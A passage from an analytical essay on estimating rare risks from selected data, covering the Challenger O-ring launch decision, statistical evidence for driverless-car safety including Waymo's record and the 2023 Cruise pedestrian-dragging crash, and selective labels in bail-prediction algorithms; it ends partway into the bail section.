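The main discussion began at 8:45 in the evening and linked 34 people at Thiokol's plant in Utah, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. Thiokol's engineers reviewed the history of seal damage and their test results. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the first ring, perhaps until the joint had opened too far for the second ring to seal it. His best evidence came from the January 1985 flight, after which he had found jet-black grease between the rings, along 80 degrees of the circumference in one booster and 110 degrees in the other.

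Someone replied that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, with the rings at 75°F. Boisjoly said there had been much less of it on that flight. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get more data on the rubber's resilience. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

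Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, did not accept this. He thought the charts did not change the existing case for flying, which was that the first ring would seal by itself. In two tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed before a joint would have opened, although the test rig was not an actual joint. Mulloy also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

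Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, pointed to tests in which a ring sealed even with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. At about 11 o'clock, Thiokol recommended launching.

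Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, the company had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, because five of the seals did not fail even on *Challenger*. Requiring proof of failure to stop a launch means treating any probability of failure short of certainty as zero.

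### Adding the flights without damage

The exchange about the January and October flights shows how temperature came to look irrelevant. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers compared temperatures only among flights with seal damage and did not consider how often damage occurred among all flights at a given temperature.

Seven flights had returned with field-joint damage, at ring temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these flights each had two damaged joints, and the other five had one each. A plot of these seven flights alone shows damage across the whole temperature range and no obvious trend.

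The other flights change the picture. All 16 inspected flights without field-joint damage had ring temperatures of 66°F or more. Counting every inspected flight in the Commission's table gives:

| Ring temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 11% |

The Commission counted damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. The 20 include a flight whose boosters were lost at sea, so 3 out of 19 is more accurate, but the difference hardly matters.

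The managers needed to know how likely damage was in cold weather, but a plot of damaged flights shows only the temperatures at which damage occurred. Warm launches outnumbered cold ones by almost five to one, so a 16 per cent damage rate in warm weather produced nearly as many damaged flights as a 100 per cent rate in cold weather. This is a simple case of selected observations, because the plot left out the undamaged flights, although NASA had records of them.

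If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or 1 in 253. This figure overstates the evidence for an effect of temperature a little, because someone looking for a pattern could have drawn the line between cold and warm elsewhere.

A change in how the seals were tested might also explain the apparent effect of temperature. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings, and in early 1984 they raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch for all field joints. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the ring. Of the 8 inspected flights before the change, 1 had field-joint damage, compared with 6 of the 15 after it, and all four cold flights came after the change.

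Not entirely. Among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all 4 of the cold ones had damage, but only 2 of the 11 warm ones did. The pressure probably made damage more common, and cold made it more common still. (The Rogers Commission gives the rate after the change as 56 per cent, but its flight-by-flight table shows 40.)

The best evidence for launching came from ground tests in which Thiokol fired full-size motors at 40, 45 and 49°F and found no damage to the seals. Mulloy cited these tests in defence of the launch. But Thiokol assembled and fired those motors on their sides, and workers smoothed out the putty by hand before firing. No one smoothed the putty on the launch pad, so the test motors were a different and probably safer population than the motors that flew.

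### Extending the curve to 31°F

The table stops at 53°F, and the decision was about a much colder morning. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the risk at temperatures where the shuttle had never flown. A simple version is easy to reproduce. If $p$ is the probability that a flight has any field-joint damage and $T$ is the ring temperature in °F, the curve that best fits the 23 inspected flights is

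$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 14.45 - 0.224\,T$$

The estimated chance of damage is 9 per cent at 75°F, 73 per cent at 60°F, 93 per cent at 53°F and above 99.9 per cent at 31°F.

The last figure is far less certain than it looks. With so few flights, the usual 95 per cent interval at 31°F runs from 47 per cent to almost 100, and the slope is only just distinguishable from zero. The interval also assumes that the curve keeps its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest flight, although the flights cover a range of only 28 degrees. No flight was cold enough to test this assumption. The curve would be too optimistic if rubber stiffens abruptly at some lower temperature, or too pessimistic if the cold-weather motor tests are a better guide than they seem.

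The curve also predicts damage rather than the loss of a shuttle, and all seven damaged flights returned safely. To estimate the probability of losing a shuttle, as Dalal and his colleagues went on to do, we also need the chance that hot gas gets past the first ring and the chance that the second ring then fails. The flights provided very little information about either, because heat had reached the second ring of a field joint only on the January 1985 flight, and that ring held.

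So a statistician consulted that evening could have said with some confidence that the seals were likely to suffer damage, but much less about whether the crew would survive it. That would still have been useful, because Mulloy's side had been arguing that temperature did not distinguish damaged flights from undamaged ones, and the complete record contradicted that claim.

### How damage became acceptable

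By then, seal damage alone would not have alarmed NASA's managers, even though the designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a ring eroded 0.053 inches deep, nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. That erosion remained the deepest ever found in a field joint.

More damage followed in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could not go deeper than 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing. Based on this margin of about 5 per cent, NASA recorded that the problem was no reason to delay future launches. Later tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted at most 0.070. This time Marshall imposed a formal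 constraint on launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle, because tests had shown that the backup ring might stop working once the joint bent. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still treated the ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases. In February 1985, Thiokol warned that low temperature had made blow-by more likely on the January flight. Its 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page by the time it reached the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature.

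In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People judged each new instance of damage against what they had already accepted, so a departure from the design gradually became normal. On her account, the managers were mostly following their organisation's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Feynman more harshly called it "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to relax the standards for the next flight.

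A safe return after damage is a near miss. It is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the seals can survive some erosion, but it does not show how much. Suppose that damage to a field joint leads to disaster 10 per cent of the time. The chance that seven damaged flights all return is then 0.9 to the power 7, or 48 per cent. The shuttle's record up to January 1986 was therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted. The damage was also a warning, because the joint was doing something its designers had thought impossible, but the managers gave this less and less weight as the flights went by.

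*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments that found the same tendency. Participants made decisions about simulated space missions, and those who knew that earlier missions had narrowly escaped harm chose the riskier option more often than those who did not. The near misses seemed to make a given probability feel less dangerous without changing the probability that people would state if asked. If this is right, asking managers for a probability would not have been enough to reveal their complacency.

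The feeling of safety spread to the whole programme. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle far below the estimates of working engineers. The flight record could not show who was right, because at a risk of 1 in 20 per flight, 24 flights in a row will return safely 29 per cent of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 8 per flight. A very low estimate therefore had to rest on confidence in the design, and the joints were not behaving as anyone had predicted.

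### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that Thiokol had the right conclusion and the evidence for it, but never plotted damage against temperature for all the flights on one graph. He drew that graph, and it clearly shows the danger of launching in the cold.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that Tufte had misunderstood both the argument and the situation. They said the engineers did not have all the temperatures that his graph needs, and that he had confused air temperature with ring temperature. Boisjoly based his case on the way cold slows a seal as well as on a count of past damage.

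The testimony supports much of this reply. Boisjoly spoke mainly about timing, resilience and the blackened grease, and the 53°F limit was a calculated ring temperature. But the Rogers Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. They should have done it in the year after the January 1985 flight. It seems unfair to blame the engineers for not doing it in the few hours before a teleconference.

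The graph also might not have changed the decision. It would have countered the objection about the October flight but not Mason's argument that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which was about whether damage mattered.

### Managers, engineers or the curve

The managers would have saved seven lives by deferring to the engineers, but deference is less clearly right as a general rule, because there were engineers on both sides. In 1977 Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called the joint design unacceptable, while Thiokol's engineers doubted that there was a serious problem. Hardy, a senior engineering manager, supported *Challenger*'s launch after discussing the data with several of his advisers during the break and finding that none disagreed with him. Thiokol's engineers later testified that they had been discussing the joints' problems in cold weather for years, according to the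 Marshall center's history *Power to Explore*. Yet in December 1985 the company had asked NASA to close its file on the unsolved problem of seal erosion.

Their recommendation also had a weakness. They proposed 53°F because it was the lowest temperature they had experience with, but the flight at 53°F had the worst blow-by, and the fitted curve gives a 93 per cent chance of damage there. That made it hard to defend as a safety limit. Even Allan McDonald, the senior Thiokol manager at Kennedy, who opposed the launch, said he could see why NASA took issue with it. But he couldn't understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he thought the motor might be qualified.

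The engineers had a stronger argument when they said they did not know what would happen so far outside their experience. Heeding every such warning would be expensive. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because of ice on the pad. The Rogers Commission found that the ice played no part in the accident, though it still thought the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. Judged only by outcomes, the engineers' warning was right and Rockwell's was a false alarm, but in both cases NASA asked the contractor to prove that launching was dangerous, when the contractor would normally have had to show that it was safe.

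Comparing the harm of a delay with the harm of a disaster should have settled the matter. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or later in the day. Suppose that losing a shuttle and its crew is as bad as 1,000 one-day delays. A one-day delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 1,000, and nobody who had seen the complete flight record could have been confident that the cold added less risk than that. The fitted curve therefore only had to show that the extra risk might well exceed this threshold, even if its estimate at 31°F was inaccurate.

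Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, regarded the question as resolved at their level, and the officials with the final say, NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore, and the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, did not hear about Thiokol's objections before the launch. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F, but that Thiokol and Marshall had since agreed there was no problem. When asked later, he said he was certain his view would have changed if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. That is easy to say after an accident, but by his account he had been told that the disagreement was over. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had changed position.

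## Driverless cars: what miles without a fatal crash can show

Twenty-four safe flights were too few to show that the shuttle was safe. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, but a road death is far rarer per mile than a lost shuttle was per flight. The true risk for a fleet of cars is the long-run number of crashes per mile. In a single crash in San Francisco in 2023, a car drove off with a pedestrian underneath it, and the true risk in that case is the risk that someone with fuller information would have seen.

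### Where 275 million miles comes from

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher.

The calculation is the rule of three solved for distance. If $F$ is the chance of a death in any one mile at the human rate, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of covering $n$ miles without a death when

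$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The required mileage depends on what is counted and on the human death rate. Driverless Future, a blog, counts fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million miles. Using the 2024 human rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles would lower the requirement to 250 million.

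A bigger difficulty is that a fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail the test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 22 per cent. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to 435 million miles, and after two, to 578 million.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose that a fleet's death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over $n$ miles, the expected difference in deaths grows in proportion to $n$, while the random scatter in the fleet's count grows only with the square root of $n$. The fleet therefore has to drive until the difference is large compared with the scatter. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the fleet's, the distance is

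$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The first number in the bracket limits a fleet that is no safer than human drivers to a 5 per cent chance of passing. The second gives a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer an 80 per cent chance.

Showing that a driverless fleet has a fatality rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99, with each count typically varying by about 10 either way. If one accepts a 50 per cent chance of missing the improvement, 5 billion miles are enough. For a 5 per cent improvement, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

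*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection hardly affects RAND's estimates in the billions of miles, since even 5 billion miles would produce 43 deaths in the improved fleet. It matters for large improvements in safety. For a fleet five times safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives a requirement of 177 million miles, over which one would expect less than half a death. An exact calculation gives a requirement of about 580 million miles.

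It is therefore possible to demonstrate a large improvement in safety, but practically impossible to demonstrate a slight one. RAND's "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release, so evidence about deaths would have to come from cars already carrying the public.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

The largest published record belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

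The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It publishes rates and percentage differences, from which one can work back to approximate counts and 95 per cent intervals. These treat the human rate as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
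| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The estimates have also been stable as the miles accumulated. Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction over 220 million, although the second total includes the first.

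The advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. In front-to-rear crashes, they had 88, compared with 169 expected. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, they had 9, compared with 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it includes in the top row of the table but does not report separately. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's requirement, but that requirement assumes no deaths. It also uses a national rate that includes freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. If Waymo's cars really are five times safer in terms of deaths, about 300 million more miles should be enough to show that they beat the national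 rate. That would take about a year and a half at the 4 million miles a week Waymo has reported.

Waymo has also reconstructed, in simulation, fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulation being accurate, and they cannot show new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

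### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume a constant crash rate, but a driverless fleet's rate can change when its software is updated or it moves to a city with different roads and drivers. Human drivers change too, but a software update can introduce the same mistake into every car on the same day.

Waymo's record in a new city may prove little about its safety there. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes because it has had none. By the rule of three, 8.6 million miles without such a crash are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of driving that far without one. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious-injury crash give an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15.

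Any confidence about serious crashes in Atlanta therefore rests mostly on data from other cities. Some of that data probably applies to Atlanta, because Waymo's injury crash rates vary less between cities than human drivers' rates do. The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in its five cities range only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. But the pattern comes from just five cities, none of which gets much snow.

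Waymo pools crash data from all its software versions. It argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison, and that studies of older safety technology often group several manufacturers together. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's effect on crashes so far, but it does not show that the latest version is safe. Waymo relies on pre-release tests and a written safety argument to show that.

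*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It treats the assumption that nothing changes as a best case, which is useful for exposing overconfident claims, and calculates how much driving adds to existing confidence. Suppose tests have made engineers 90 per cent sure that a new version causes 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and leave a 10 per cent chance that it causes 0.21, the rate for human drivers. After 10 million miles without a serious crash, they should be 98.5 per cent sure of the lower rate. The mileage alone could not rule out the human rate. The increase in confidence is only as trustworthy as the original 90 per cent, and developers of software that generates text depend on earlier tests in the same way when they estimate the risk of rare failures.

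Injury crashes are more frequent than fatal ones, so they give information sooner. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 7. Injury counts would therefore soon show if a version of the system had lost most of that advantage, but not if it was worse only in some rare and deadly situation.

A crash record can also miss dangerous behaviour. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, and in December the company recalled its software to correct the problem. Near misses like this don't change the crash or injury figures, but they should raise the estimated risk to children. Some of the recorded miles were also driven with software that behaved differently from the corrected version.

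### The human crashes nobody reported

Records of human drivers' crashes are also incomplete. A driver who dents another car may exchange details and never call the police. Waymo, by contrast, must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

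Police records are therefore a selected sample, and minor crashes are the most likely to be missing. Comparing these records with all the crashes a driverless fleet reports makes the fleet look more dangerous than it is. For instance, Google's cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles of early tests, but 7 were too minor to require a report to California's motor vehicle department.

Waymo avoids much of the problem by comparing its cars with human drivers on injuries and airbag deployments instead of deaths. For injury crashes, it also corrects the human rate, using a government estimate that 32 per cent of them are not reported to police. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 raises it by 47 per cent. Without this correction, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

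The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain because it comes from national surveys and insurance data, has no confidence interval, and may not fit particular cities. An earlier edition of the same government study put the share of missing injuries at 25 per cent. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo gives the unreported share as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another, which is a good reason not to rely on comparisons of minor crashes. Waymo applies no correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments. If some of those human crashes also go unreported, the table understates both the human crash rate and Waymo's advantage.

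A mismatch of units can cause an even bigger error. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash has to compare its rate with the second figure. Using the first would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

### Can a company mark its own record?

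Waymo did this analysis itself. Seven Waymo employees wrote an early version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which covers 7.1 million miles. The method has since passed peer review. Waymo publishes the mileage and the list of crashes so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they still depend on the company's reports of what happened.

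Critics point out that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted people, so a better record than their average does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. That reply is fair for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but less helpful to a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

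Human drivers also have older cars on average. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses this difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models.

Robotaxis sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure, but this doesn't seem to explain the drop in injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much. Waymo also weights the human crash rate by the districts where its cars drive, though it cannot yet do the same for the time of day. Analysts cautioned that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

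The serious-injury figure could overstate the improvement because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes, and marks a case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report in time. Only three crashes have been confirmed as causing serious injuries. Five more would reduce the estimated improvement from 95 to 86 per cent, which would still be large.

In 2023, Cruise, Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, told regulators about a collision but didn't explain the worst part of it. The omission made it a practical question how far to trust a company's account of its own crashes.

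### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, said the collision was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles. By the rule of three, 5 million miles without a pedestrian injury are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 injuries per million miles. The rate for human drivers in Waymo's areas is about 0.34, so the record had not shown that Cruise's cars were safer for pedestrians.

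At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her there at 21.7 miles per hour. The impact carried her onto the Nissan and then threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

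In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) published an analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The car's sensors had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Its software predicted where she and the Nissan would go and checked whether either would enter the car's path. It did not check whether they might hit each other, although almost two seconds before the collision their predicted paths were consistent with one.

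The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. After that first impact, the Cruise car's software identified her only intermittently. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, because it had detected an occupied space ahead. It hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later, with her underneath.

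Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. But the firm also calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had requested braking the moment she landed. This calculation is hard to reconcile with the firm's statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, two seconds earlier.

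Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He notes that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. In his view, a pedestrian stuck in the next lane and then struck by another vehicle should have been enough warning.

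### Why the car moved off again

The car's software detected the collision but got its location wrong. It relied on where the laser sensors had last tracked the woman, and just before impact the car's own body hid all of her from them except her raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software classified this one as a side impact, which triggered the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not register the position as a stopping place. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact classification or the map had been correct.

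The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The system applied the same collision rules to pedestrians and unidentified small objects, so its failure to recognise her as a person did not cause the dragging.

There was other evidence that something was wrong. The left front wheel had gone over her, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Koopman says the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

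Nobody has published any probability the software assigned to a person being under the car, so one cannot calculate the gap between estimated and true risk. But the software chose the manoeuvre as if the danger were in blocking traffic, although the side camera's picture showed that moving was much more dangerous. Exponent had no doubt that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

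### What the remote staff saw

Cruise employed contractors in Arizona who could connect to a car after an incident. Within seconds, the car sent them a three-second video of the collision. They connected to its cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

According to an employee's notes from interviews more than a week later, one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman takes this as evidence that the remote team knew about the dragging almost at once. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, was more cautious because it could not interview either operator. According to the notes, the operators saw a serious collision and a moving car, but it is unclear whether they realised that the woman was still underneath.

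What they saw did not reach Cruise's managers. A contractor at the scene also found blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the car. Just after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. An engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved after the impact, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. In meetings with regulators later that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, in several cases over poor internet connections, but did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

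The published investigations have limits too. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis has large redactions. Still, the analysis's main findings are easier to believe because they are unfavourable to the company that paid for it.

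### The driver, the car or the remote operator

The mileage is good evidence for preferring a Waymo car to an average human driver on an ordinary trip through streets Waymo already serves, at least for avoiding injuries. It is much weaker evidence for deferring to the car's software in an unusual situation, because a fleet can have a low average crash rate and still respond badly to situations it has rarely encountered.

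Before the impact in the Cruise collision, only the car, not a remote operator, could have braked in time. Afterwards, the car could have stayed where it was while an operator looked at the side camera, and Koopman argues that it should have needed permission from the remote centre before moving. A stopped car may block an ambulance or cause another crash, and San Francisco officials had already complained about robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. But the risk from waiting a few seconds was small compared with the risk of driving over someone.

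Remote help usually begins when the car's software requests it. Waymo says its remote staff give the car extra information in difficult or uncommon situations. This works when the software detects that a situation is difficult. The Cruise car had already classified the impact and chosen its next manoeuvre, so it needed a rule to stay stopped after any unexplained contact until a person had checked, even if the software had identified a safe place to go.

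## Bail: judges, algorithms and outcomes nobody observes

Investigators eventually established what the Cruise car had done, but when a judge jails someone awaiting trial, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. Judges can also set money bail, and defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. In New York City, the judge has to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. In many other places, the judge also has to predict whether the defendant would commit a new crime. The true risk here is the long-run frequency with which defendants of a given kind would miss court, or get arrested again, if the court released all of them. Judges rarely state their estimates of this risk, so researchers have to infer them from which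 defendants the judges release.

### What the records leave out

Bail is the standard example of selective labels because a court has outcomes only for the defendants it released. Judges also see things the file omits, such as a defendant's demeanour or a relative at the hearing. If they use what they see, the released and jailed defendants differ in ways the file doesn't show.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who seem calm and jails the 40 who seem agitated. What the record then shows depends on what agitation means:

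| Agitated defendants are really | Calm, released: missed court | Agitated, jailed: would have missed court | Risk in the record | True risk for all 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| riskier | 10% | 40% | 10% | 22% | −12 points |
| no different | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| safer | 30% | 10% | 30% | 22% | +8 points |

Now suppose an algorithm that sees only the file recommends releasing all 100, and an analyst tests this proposal against the record. If agitated defendants are riskier, the analyst expects 10 missed court dates but 22 occur, so the algorithm looks better than it is. If they are safer, the analyst expects 30 but 22 occur, so the algorithm looks worse than it is. Nobody can tell from the record alone which row is true, because the column for jailed defendants can't be observed.

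A cruder error is to count jailed defendants as people who didn't miss court, which gives a judge who jails everyone a perfect record.

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains why this often fails for bail decisions, even if the file contains everything the judge saw. If judges jail every defendant of some kind, the record contains no released defendants of that kind to weight more heavily. The paper suggests treating consistent decisions by experts as evidence about the missing outcomes. That seems reasonable when the experts are right, but judges can also agree on a mistake, and a court that never releases a certain kind of defendant will not discover that they were safe to release (the hot stove effect again).

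### New York, 2008 to 2013

The best-known attempt to work around the problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), who used records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later followed the same steps in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted 1,460,462 cases, of which 758,027 came to a decision about release. Judges released about 74 per cent of those defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date.

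The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants by a few yes-or-no questions about the file, and each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. The researchers tested the model on cases kept out of the training data. Their headline results refer to "crime", which in the main analysis means missing court, the only risk that New York's judges were supposed to consider.

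One finding requires no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges released almost half of the people whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released then missed court. The judges had treated many of these high-risk defendants like ordinary cases.

The larger claims come from a simulation in which the model decides whom to jail. Jailing the same number of people, it reduces crime by up to 24.7 per cent, which means roughly 84 missed court dates per 1,000 defendants instead of 112. Alternatively, it can jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no change in crime, or roughly 153 per 1,000 defendants instead of 264.

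To run this simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assign outcomes to the jailed defendants. They first assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. If judges had jailed the riskier people among those with similar files, as in the first row of the table, the simulation would overstate how well the algorithm performs.

### Comparing lenient with strict judges

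Their answer to this problem relies on some judges being more lenient than others. In New York, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is sitting in that courtroom on that shift. Assignment within a courtroom and shift is therefore close to random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls this method *contraction*.

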